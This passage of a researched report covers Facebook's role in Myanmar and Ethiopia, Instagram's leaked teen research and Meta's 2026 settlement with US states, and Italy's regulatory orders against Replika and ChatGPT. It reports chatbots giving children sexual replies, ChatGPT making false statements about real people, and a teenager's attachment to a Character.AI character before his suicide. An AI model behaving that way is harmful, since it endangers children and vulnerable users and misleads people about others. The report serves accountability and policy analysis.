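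A similar case arose during Ethiopia's civil war. In late 2021, someone shot Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, outside the family home in the northern town of Bahir Dar. *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports Meareg's claims that Facebook's algorithm promoted posts for weeks that called for his father's murder and gave his address, and that the company did nothing when he repeatedly asked it to remove them. Meareg and the non-profit Foxglove are making these claims in a lawsuit that no court has yet heard. If the claims are accurate, Facebook had already publicly admitted being too slow in Myanmar when it failed in Ethiopia, much as it had with the photograph of the aid worker in 2014.

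Rohingya refugees now face similar campaigns in other countries. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips on Facebook appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight. Police believe the clips set off the attack. One man in the clips says their makers misused his photograph. In a commentary on these events, *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, 2026), Ashley Kinseth argues that Facebook is cutting back its already limited moderation.

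Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts with serious hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok over one year, and examined 232 on Facebook. The sample is too small to compare with 2018, but it shows that the problem persists. Facebook made its promises about Myanmar voluntarily, so no regulator could hold the company to them if it reduced its efforts.

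### The claims in court

A Rohingya refugee sued Meta in the United States in 2021, and a second woman later joined the case. They alleged that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hatred of the Rohingya, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the trial court dismissed the complaint without mentioning Section 230. But the federal appeals court for the western states relied on that law when it upheld the dismissal on April 28, 2026. Internet Cases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* examines the plaintiffs' attempt to avoid Section 230 by asking the judges to apply foreign law instead.

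Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that in June the women were seeking a rehearing by the full court, which Meta opposed. Unless a court revives their case, they cannot use discovery to find out what Facebook's staff did with the warnings from 2013 to 2017. Meareg filed his suit in Kenya in 2022 and was still waiting for a hearing in August 2026.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on November 19, 2026, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The judges voted nine to six that the country had broken the Genocide Convention, and ordered it to pay compensation, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). They said Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya. The ruling binds Myanmar and imposes no duty on Meta, but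 the judgment mentions Facebook 37 times, according to a social media post by Staschen (2026).

When Facebook took down the Myanmar military's pages in 2018, it kept copies. In 2020 it began giving data from that archive to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in the country. The IIMM later prepared a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. IIMM's *ICJ* lists that report among the material the body shared for the genocide case at the International Court of Justice.

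## Instagram and teenagers: from leaked research to a court settlement

Facebook's critics in Myanmar had to gather their own evidence, but much of the evidence about Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, came from company researchers who asked teenagers how the app affected them. A former employee leaked their findings in 2021. State attorneys general investigated, sued in 2023, and in August 2026 reached a settlement that will limit most American teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook. An earlier change, in 2019, followed a BBC interview with a bereaved British father.

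### Molly Russell and the ban on self-harm images

Molly Russell died by suicide in November 2017, aged 14. Her family later found that she had been viewing posts about depression, self-harm and suicide, according to HuffPost UK's *Molly Russell's Father Claims Instagram 'Helped Kill Her'*. Her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC in January 2019 that he had "no doubt that Instagram helped kill my daughter". He blamed the app's algorithms for leading her to more such material.

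The Telegraph had described the same problem months earlier, when it found that Instagram recommended graphic images and similar accounts to users who liked self-harm accounts (Fortune, 2019). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised changes only after Ian Russell had spoken and Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, had warned technology companies that he might legislate.

On February 7, 2019, about two weeks after the interview, *Changes We're Making to Do More* (Mosseri, 2019) announced a ban on graphic images of self-harm. Instagram would still allow milder posts, because they might be a cry for help, but would keep them out of search results and recommendations (CBS News, *Instagram changes rules on self-harm postings after suicide*). That October, it extended the ban to drawings, cartoons and memes (Dawson, 2019, *Instagram bans drawings and memes depicting self-harm*).

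Mosseri wrote that the company had seen its failings "over the past month", so the interview and the political reaction almost certainly sped up the ban. The minister's threat came too soon after the interview to tell which mattered more.

A coroner examined Molly's death in September 2022. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and about 2,100 of them related to depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression "and the negative effects of online content".

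### What the leaked surveys asked

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal. On September 14 the newspaper published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls*, part of a longer series. Haugen revealed her identity on television on October 3 and testified to the Senate two days later.

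Three figures from the article became famous:

- 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.
- More than 40% of the teenagers who had felt unattractive said the feeling began on Instagram.
- Among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram.

Each figure describes only the teenagers who already had the problem. In the study behind the body-image figure, researchers asked users whether they had recently struggled with any of twelve issues, such as loneliness, anxiety or body image. They then asked those who said yes whether Instagram made the issue better, made it worse or had no effect. Only about 150 girls answered the question on body image. The figures on suicidal thoughts came from a survey of about 2,500 British and American teenagers.

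Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, published a rebuttal, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, on September 26. She wrote that the research did not measure cause and effect, and that some of it relied on only 40 teenagers. Of the girls with body-image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and about 46% said it made no difference. On the other eleven issues, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. About 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram.

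Her objection to the headline numbers was sound. A girl can be wrong about why she feels bad, and the phrase "one in three teenage girls", from one of Facebook's own slides, left out that the figure covered only girls who already had the problem. But even a small percentage can be serious on a service this large. About 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day, so a problem found in 1% of those surveyed would affect about 220,000 of them if the survey was representative, which Facebook did not claim. The leak also showed that staff had told the company about the problem by 2019, two years before the public learned of it.

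### Seven years of safeguards

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, was already preparing some protections for teenagers before the leak. The table lists the main protections and the events around them.

| Date | Safeguard | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2019 | Ban on graphic self-harm images | Ian Russell's interview two weeks earlier |
| July 27, 2021 | New accounts private by default for under-16s | A British code on children's data, in force from September 2 |
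| September 27, 2021 | Pause of Instagram Kids, a planned version for under-13s | The Journal's article 13 days earlier |
| December 7, 2021 | Optional reminders to take a break | Mosseri's Senate testimony the next day |
| March 16, 2022 | Parental supervision tools in the United States | A promise Instagram made when it paused Instagram Kids |
| September 17, 2024 | Teen Accounts | A House committee's vote on child safety bills the next day |
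| October 14, 2025 | Teen content settings modelled on PG-13 film ratings | A critical test of Teen Accounts three weeks earlier |

The leak was the main reason Facebook paused Instagram Kids. In May 2021, forty-four attorneys general had asked the company to drop the project, but it continued. Mosseri still defended the idea when he paused it. The leak cannot explain the private accounts, because Instagram introduced them seven weeks before the Journal's article. British regulation is a more likely cause.

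Meta made several of its other announcements close to an appearance before lawmakers, which suggests that it timed them for political effect. But engineers need months to build such features, so a hearing is more likely to have affected when Meta announced a feature than to have led Meta to build it.

Instagram's most extensive safety measure was Teen Accounts, which made the accounts of users under 18 private by default, restricted who could message them, filtered sensitive content and muted notifications overnight. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Instagram also reminded teenagers to leave after an hour, but they could ignore the reminder. Meta extended Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025 and reported 54 million in use, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

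*Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Meta had also run more than 3,500 national television commercials for Teen Accounts since November 2025. The campaign stopped in January and resumed during jury selection for the states' trial.

### Did the tools work?

Arturo Béjar led user safety engineering teams at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. In 2021 he helped run a survey that asked users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. About one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance. Béjar emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg on October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had never received a reply.

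Meta usually published a different measure, the percentage of views that went to posts that broke its rules. One abusive message hardly changes a percentage based on billions of views, and a message can upset a child without breaking a rule. Meta replied to Béjar that it used both surveys and counts of violations, and that they measure different things. That is correct, but only the survey would detect an unwanted advance that Meta's rules permitted.

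In September 2025, Béjar and researchers at New York University and Northeastern University published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with child-safety groups including the Molly Rose Foundation, which was set up in Molly Russell's memory. They listed 53 safety features that Instagram had announced and could test 47 of them using accounts they created.

- 30 features (64%) were ineffective or no longer available.
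- 9 (19%) reduced harm but had limitations.
- 8 (17%) worked as Instagram had described.

Small changes in spelling, for instance, got round the block on searches about eating disorders. Reuters reproduced some of the failures. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It did not publish the data for outsiders to check. The testers chose which features to count and how to grade them, and a tool may still protect ordinary users even if a determined researcher can defeat it.

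In a smaller test that spring, young volunteers for two campaign groups, Design It For Us and Accountable Tech, ran five teen accounts for two weeks, and Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five. Meta answered that the volunteers had found only 61 such items, less than 0.3% of what they had probably seen. Both statements can be true, because the first measures the share of accounts affected and the second measures the share of content seen.

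A simpler weakness of optional tools is that few people turn them on. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that less than 1% of young American users used parental supervision and less than 2% used some other safety tools. These figures became public through litigation, at least three years after Meta presented parental tools as an answer to its critics.

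### The trials of 2026

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) describes how the attorneys general's investigation followed the Journal's reporting. On October 24, 2023, dozens of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its platforms to hook young people, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

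Suing over design helped the states and families avoid Section 230, the law that had protected Meta in the Rohingya refugees' case. A plaintiff who objects to notifications or endless feeds can argue that the company built these features itself, whereas users wrote the posts. Massachusetts' highest court accepted this argument on April 10, 2026, and let the state's claims against Meta proceed.

By then two juries had found against the company. On March 24, jurors in Santa Fe decided that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. They imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each violation. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a judge added $567 million in August after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance. The judge also limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month and barred Meta's AI chatbots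 from romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors.

The day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and ordered them to pay a combined $6 million to the plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, but both settled before the trial, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Jury Selection Continues, Debrief on Snap & TikTok Settlements*. The sum is trivial for Meta, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that lawyers use to estimate what similar claims are worth, and thousands of similar claims were pending.

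The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. Béjar, the first witness, said Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 and had "no goals, no metrics" for finding them, although it was very good at finding fake accounts, according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026). Mosseri, who began testifying a week later, defended Meta's record. Zuckerberg was due to follow. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible.

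The parties settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify, and District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement that day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

### What Meta agreed to

The agreement lets the states enforce Meta's promises in court, most of them for ten years. Meta has until late February 2027 to make the main product changes, which apply only to users in the participating states and territories.

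Meta limits users under 18 to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined. After that, the feeds stop until midnight. Time on a second account also counts if Meta can link the accounts by device, phone number or email address. Private messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count. A teenager can't raise the limit without a supervising parent. This is the main difference from the old reminders, which a teenager could dismiss.

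Because so few families use parental supervision, most teenagers will probably stay on the default, although some will now have a reason to ask a parent to enrol.

Teenagers can't open their feeds from midnight to 6 a.m., but they can still send messages. Meta will mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.

**Age assurance.** The limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. It has until August 2027 to start estimating or verifying the age of every user in the participating states. The agreement caps how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult. A commercial tool may misclassify up to 10% of users aged 16 and 17 and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta's own tools may at first misclassify up to 14% and 7%, with the caps falling to 10% and 5% after another year. Even a compliant system could treat one in ten 16-year-olds as adults, leaving them without the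 other safeguards, and the caps don't count teenagers who deliberately cheat.

New users who have not completed an age check within 14 days get a teenager's account, whatever age they state. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, points out that the agreement sets no limit on the opposite error, mistaking adults for teenagers, and that adults affected by it can only appeal.

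Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the independent auditor together. The auditor can see internal documents, raw data and systems, and can question staff, but Meta may withhold legally privileged material. The auditor will produce five annual reports. If the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

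Béjar thought the age checks were "reasonably good" because someone other than Meta would measure the results. He was less happy with the rest of the agreement because it largely lets Meta define what counts as harmful content.

### Rules and money that depend on rivals

When Meta announced the settlement, it argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The agreement becomes stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, or if the law requires them to.

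| Term | At first | If all three rivals have equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's annual payments, in total | $11.66 billion | Up to $16.68 billion |

The stricter daily limit is milder than it looks, because a teenager who splits their time equally between Instagram and Facebook would still have two hours. Only a teenager who strongly prefers one app would lose up to an hour.

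The states can collect the extra money only if they also get payments at least as large from the most profitable rivals. The legal scholar Daphne Keller knows of no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) also examines TikTok's settlement with Alabama about a month later, for $116.2 million plus another $183.8 million if enough other states sign. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's.

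That matters because, under another clause, a state that gives a rival easier terms on time limits, age checks or oversight must ease Meta's terms to match. Alabama signed both agreements, so Meta may be able to ask for looser rules there. The arrangement gives states a reason to pursue TikTok, but it could also weaken the Meta settlement if they accept too little from TikTok.

The published totals differ mainly because people added up different things. PPC Land worked through the payment schedules:

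- The ten annual payments come to $16.68 billion, of which $5.02 billion depends on rivals.
- Meta pays $459 million to settle the Cambridge Analytica complaints.
- It pays $75 million towards the states' legal costs.

The annual payments and the Cambridge Analytica money total $17.14 billion, matching the $17.1 billion that most states announced. Legal costs bring the total to $17.21 billion. Klibanoff (2026) reported that Texas made its own agreement for more than $1 billion, with a similar two-hour limit. Adding Texas gives roughly $18 billion, the sum in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and in Meta's announcement. Meta's division of that sum into $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional does not quite match the schedules.

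Accounts of who signed differ mostly because of Texas. Meta (2026) lists 52 attorneys general, including the one from Texas, but the multistate agreement has 51 signatories, without Texas: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico and Florida did not join.

Even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, is only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The limits on use may cost the company more, because it earns money from the time people spend looking at advertisements.

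### What the settlement leaves alone

The agreement leaves infinite scroll in place, although it removes the point at which a user might stop. It requires only a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use and pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, named infinite scroll among the features missing from the settlement. In July the European Commission had identified it as one of the addictive features in its preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook.

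Autoplay also stays on by default, and so does the algorithm that picks what a teenager sees. In 2019, Ian Russell objected more to what Instagram's algorithms had chosen for Molly than to the hours she had spent on the app. Meta must offer a chronological feed of accounts the user follows and remind teenagers of it every 90 days. European users have had such an option for years, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute knows of no measurable improvement in young people's wellbeing from it. Meta does promise to keep its existing filters for self-harm and other sensitive material.

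Civil liberties groups object to the settlement for almost the opposite reason. A supervising parent will see the usernames of a teenager's contacts and of everyone who messages the teenager, which EFF warns could endanger young people whose homes aren't safe. EFF also fears that an attorney general could use the content rules to press Meta to hide posts about abortion or sexuality. Stronger age checks would protect more children but require adults to give up some anonymity, and any version of the settlement would have involved that trade-off to some degree.

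The public will learn little about how well these measures work. The auditor's full reports go to the states, which must apparently keep them confidential. The auditor will publish a summary of each report, without proprietary or confidential material, but the first is more than a year away. Each summary must describe how Meta has carried out the agreement, what the auditor recommended and whether Meta complied, but need not include the underlying data. Parents might read that Meta had fixed a weakness in its age checks without learning how many children had got past them.

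The agreement forbids Meta from misleading people about how well its teen safety features work, but the audit does not cover that promise, even though the dispute over Teen Accounts was about how well those features work. No one can enforce the promise unless a majority of the states' committee agrees. Outsiders who want to check Meta's claims will still need their own tests, another leak or a lawsuit.

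Lawsuits, at least, will continue, because the agreement does not settle claims by individuals or school districts. Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta settled the first federal school district case before trial in May 2026. *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date of the next trial, in a case brought by Tucson's school district.

### The disputed evidence on mental health

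Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing. The US surgeon general was more worried in a 2023 advisory, which cited research in which adolescents who spent over three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. Neither finding establishes cause, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Later that year, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the field and did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

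Experiments deal with that problem better. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with others who left for only one week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reported that the longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. These effects are real but very small, and the participants were adults.

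Meta had begun a similar experiment. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing court filings, that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then ended the project. Meta said the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better might report that they did. The same criticism applies to some degree to every study in which people quit a platform and report how they feel, since they know they have quit.

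Instagram could severely harm a few teenagers even if its average effect is small. Most teenagers do not save or share 2,100 posts about depression, self-harm and suicide in six months, and one who did would barely change a survey average. So the jury in Los Angeles could reasonably blame Meta for one young woman's injuries while scientists doubted that Instagram explains a national trend. The small average effect makes it harder to predict what a two-hour limit will achieve, particularly as none of these studies identifies two hours as a safe amount.

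Better answers would require data on what individual teenagers saw and how they felt afterwards. When it announced the settlement, Meta promised to create an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the court's judgment, so the states have no evident way to make Meta create it.

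## Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

American states took almost five years to get enforceable age checks from Meta. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), demanded age checks from the companies behind Replika and ChatGPT in early 2023, before either chatbot had caused a widely reported injury. The Garante had no special powers over AI and relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law since 2018.

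### How a privacy regulator can stop a chatbot

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" of its own. It must tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, and build these protections into its products. If it breaks these rules, the Garante can order it to comply by a set date and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

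The Garante can also impose a temporary limit on the use of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so in practice such an order closes the service in Italy. In urgent cases the Garante's president can issue the order alone, but it lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days.

If a company has an establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator normally takes the lead for the whole EU, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. If the company has no establishment in the EU, each national regulator can act on its own territory. In early 2023 the Garante treated the companies behind Replika and ChatGPT as having no establishment in the EU.

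### The order against Replika

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, generates a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante's order against it, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), begins by citing recent press reports. Journalists had tested the app and found that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The press therefore prompted this safeguard too, though here reporters had exposed a risk rather than harm that had already occurred.

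The Garante then checked the app itself. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms excluded only children under 13 and required older minors to get a parent's permission. The sign-up page asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. Replika did not block users even when they said they were underage. Reviewers in the app stores complained of sexual content. Luka also advertised the app as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. The Garante thought this could increase the risk to emotionally vulnerable people.

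The regulator made the narrower legal argument that Luka's privacy notice did not explain how the company used children's data, and that a contract could not justify that use because minors in Italy can't make contracts of this kind. Since Luka had no way to tell children from adults, the order covered every user in Italy. It took effect immediately and gave Luka 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Luka blocked access from Italy.

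### The end of erotic role play

That same month, Replika stopped offering erotic role play worldwide. Many adults had paid for it, and some thought of the chatbot as a partner. They described its sudden coldness as a rejection or a bereavement, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the Italian order had nothing to do with the change. The timing makes her claim hard to accept without evidence, but the Garante had not asked for the change. Its order applied only to Italy and did not object to sexual conversations between adults and the app.

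Luka partly reversed the change in March. It told the Garante that it now allowed sexual conversations only for users who had been active on February 1, the day before the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). It later offered to remove all sexual content from the Italian version.

The users' distress supports the Garante's view that an app designed to affect people's moods could hurt vulnerable adults. But the Garante had been thinking of harm from what the chatbot said, and had not considered what would happen if a company abruptly changed a character people had become attached to.

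### Luka's age checks

On June 22, 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to improve its privacy notice, make it easy for people to exercise their data rights, ask for a date of birth at sign-up, and stop a rejected child from entering another date. It also had to plan how to keep out under-18s, possibly with software that looked for signs of age in users' messages, and how to let users report inappropriate replies.

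Luka said in July that it had done all this. When the Garante later tested the app, it found several gaps:

- Users could change their date of birth after signing up, so a child could enter their real age and keep the account.
- The 24-hour wait after a failed age check did not work in a browser's private mode.
- The language software reacted only when users stated plainly that they were under 18, and then just asked them to confirm that they were over 18.
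- Users could report a reply, but the Garante could not find out what happened to the report.

Luka claimed that its mobile app had asked for users' ages even before the order. The Garante found no such check at sign-up in February 2023 and concluded that Luka had added one only because the regulator had intervened. That seems likely given this finding, but the safeguard that the order produced was weak.

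### The ChatGPT ban

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. OpenAI traced the fault to open-source software and fixed it that day. It told Ireland's regulator about the bug on March 23, but not Italy's.

The Garante learned of the breach from the press and opened an investigation. On March 30 its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, where ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users. The order went well beyond the bug. A later decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), sets out four objections:

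1. OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
2. It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
4. OpenAI said the service was for people aged 13 and over but did not check anyone's age, so children might get answers unsuitable for them.

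Italy was the first European country to block ChatGPT, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023). The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI withdrew the service and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government but believed it was following all privacy laws.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The table combines those that overlap.

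| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of data for training, in a notice people can read before signing up | April 30 | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training | April 30 | Added online forms |
| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | April 30 | Accepted requests for deletion but was still researching correction |
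| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | April 30 | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask for users' ages and keep out minors | April 30 | Refused under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages | May 31, to begin by September 30 | Hired the age-checking company Yoti |
| Agree on a public information campaign with the Garante | May 15 | Ran newspaper items without agreeing on them first |

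OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after the Garante accepted its response to the conditions due that month. The age check was looser than the Garante had first demanded. In its April 12 press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante had said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI instead took teenagers' word that a parent had agreed.

The ban very probably caused the age check and the new forms, which OpenAI introduced within 17 days of receiving the conditions. It may only have hastened OpenAI's other changes. The company told the Garante that it had begun documenting its legal basis on January 11, completed a draft in February and updated its privacy notice on March 14, all before the breach.

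### What changed outside Italy

OpenAI also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The forms for objecting to training were available to fewer people. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes one opt-out as open to everyone, but the Garante's 2024 decision refers to a tool for European users, and Cyprus Mail (2023) reported a form for people in the EU. On April 25, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The Garante's demands may have influenced this setting, but OpenAI could have planned it earlier.

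OpenAI applied its strictest age check only in Italy. From the autumn of 2023, users there could prove their age to Yoti with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti's software estimated age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, and Yoti sent OpenAI only the result and a session number. OpenAI did not extend age checks to other countries until years later. In 2024, Meta similarly verified all advertisers in Taiwan but not worldwide.

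### The fines and the courts

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024, and announced it on December 20. It was the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The total had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to establish a legal basis before training began, for poor notices and for the missing age checks
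- €5.68 million for mishandling the information campaign
- €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to Italy.

OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected it to become a major consumer service, and had worked quickly to comply once Europeans began to use it. The Garante replied that a company must follow the law before it processes people's data, whether or not its product becomes popular. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month media campaign to tell Italians about their rights. The Garante did not rule on ChatGPT's false statements about people and passed that question to Ireland's regulator, which had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024.

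The Court of Rome suspended the decision on March 21, 2025, and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ruling also cancelled the media campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, which was OpenAI's law firm.

In reasons published in May, the court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026). It did not clear the company of the violations. Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* that the Garante lost jurisdiction under the one-stop-shop rule once OpenAI had an Irish establishment in 2024. On this reasoning, a company can remove a case from one national regulator by establishing itself in another EU country before the decision. OpenAI says it was already setting up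 its Irish subsidiary when the breach occurred, so there is little reason to think it did so to avoid the Italian regulator.

A court annulled the fine almost three years after OpenAI had changed its service to get the ban lifted. The emergency order therefore achieved much more than the fine, which did not last long enough to serve as a warning to other companies.

Luka had also claimed an EU establishment, in the Netherlands, but gave the Garante no company name, address or documents. It did not answer the formal charges in 2024 either. In April 2025, the Garante fined it €5 million and told it to fix its age checks within 30 days. The Garante's *AI* (2025), the press release on the fine, also announced a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka's appeal was still pending in May 2026. That July, the Garante fined another companion service, Character.AI, €158,000 for poor privacy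 notices, late paperwork and weaknesses in its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

### A privacy law used for safety

Critics of this approach can point out that a chatbot may comply with a privacy law and still be dangerous. Luka corrected one of its violations by listing its legal bases in a privacy notice, which did not change what Replika told anyone. More than a third of OpenAI's fine concerned a publicity campaign. Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* quotes Robert Grosvenor of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, who said age checks could protect some of the most vulnerable people but would not address other harms from unregulated AI, such as bias and discrimination.

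In early 2023, both the GDPR and consumer protection law applied to chatbots, but the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and did not enter into force until August 2024. The GDPR allowed the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to stop a service within days, without first proving that it had injured someone.

This argument defends the bans well but the conditions less well. The Garante used the duty to build in data protection to argue that Luka should have kept children away from sexual replies, but it had no comparable argument for adults. If an adult had read a clear notice and passed an age check, the Garante had little basis under the GDPR for judging whether the chatbot's advice was safe.

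### Which harms the Garante foresaw

In its February 2023 order against Replika, the Garante warned about sexual replies to children, the lack of age checks and the companion app's effect on emotionally vulnerable people. Its March order against ChatGPT added false statements about real people. The 2023 Replika order does not mention self-harm, but the 2025 decision mentions self-harm cases that foreign media had linked to the chatbot and that had reached judicial authorities.

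With ChatGPT, the Garante focused on data and age, and did not apply its concern about vulnerable adults. None of the nine conditions covered what the chatbot should say to someone contemplating suicide, whether long conversations might make users more isolated, or when OpenAI should warn the police about a violent user. Fake images of real people were not yet an issue because ChatGPT produced only text. The conditions also did not require different answers for teenagers, so a 15-year-old who claimed to have a parent's permission could use the same chatbot as an adult.

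## Chatbots, children and people in distress

Pressure over how chatbots should answer people who talk about suicide came after Italy's orders, mostly from the United States. Bereaved parents there sued Character.AI and OpenAI, and Reuters exposed Meta's internal chatbot rules. All three companies added safeguards for teenagers between October 2024 and August 2026, but the safeguards differed greatly. Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, while OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT for them.

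### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters, many of them created by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023 and grew attached to a character modelled on a queen from the television series Game of Thrones. He died by suicide in February 2024.

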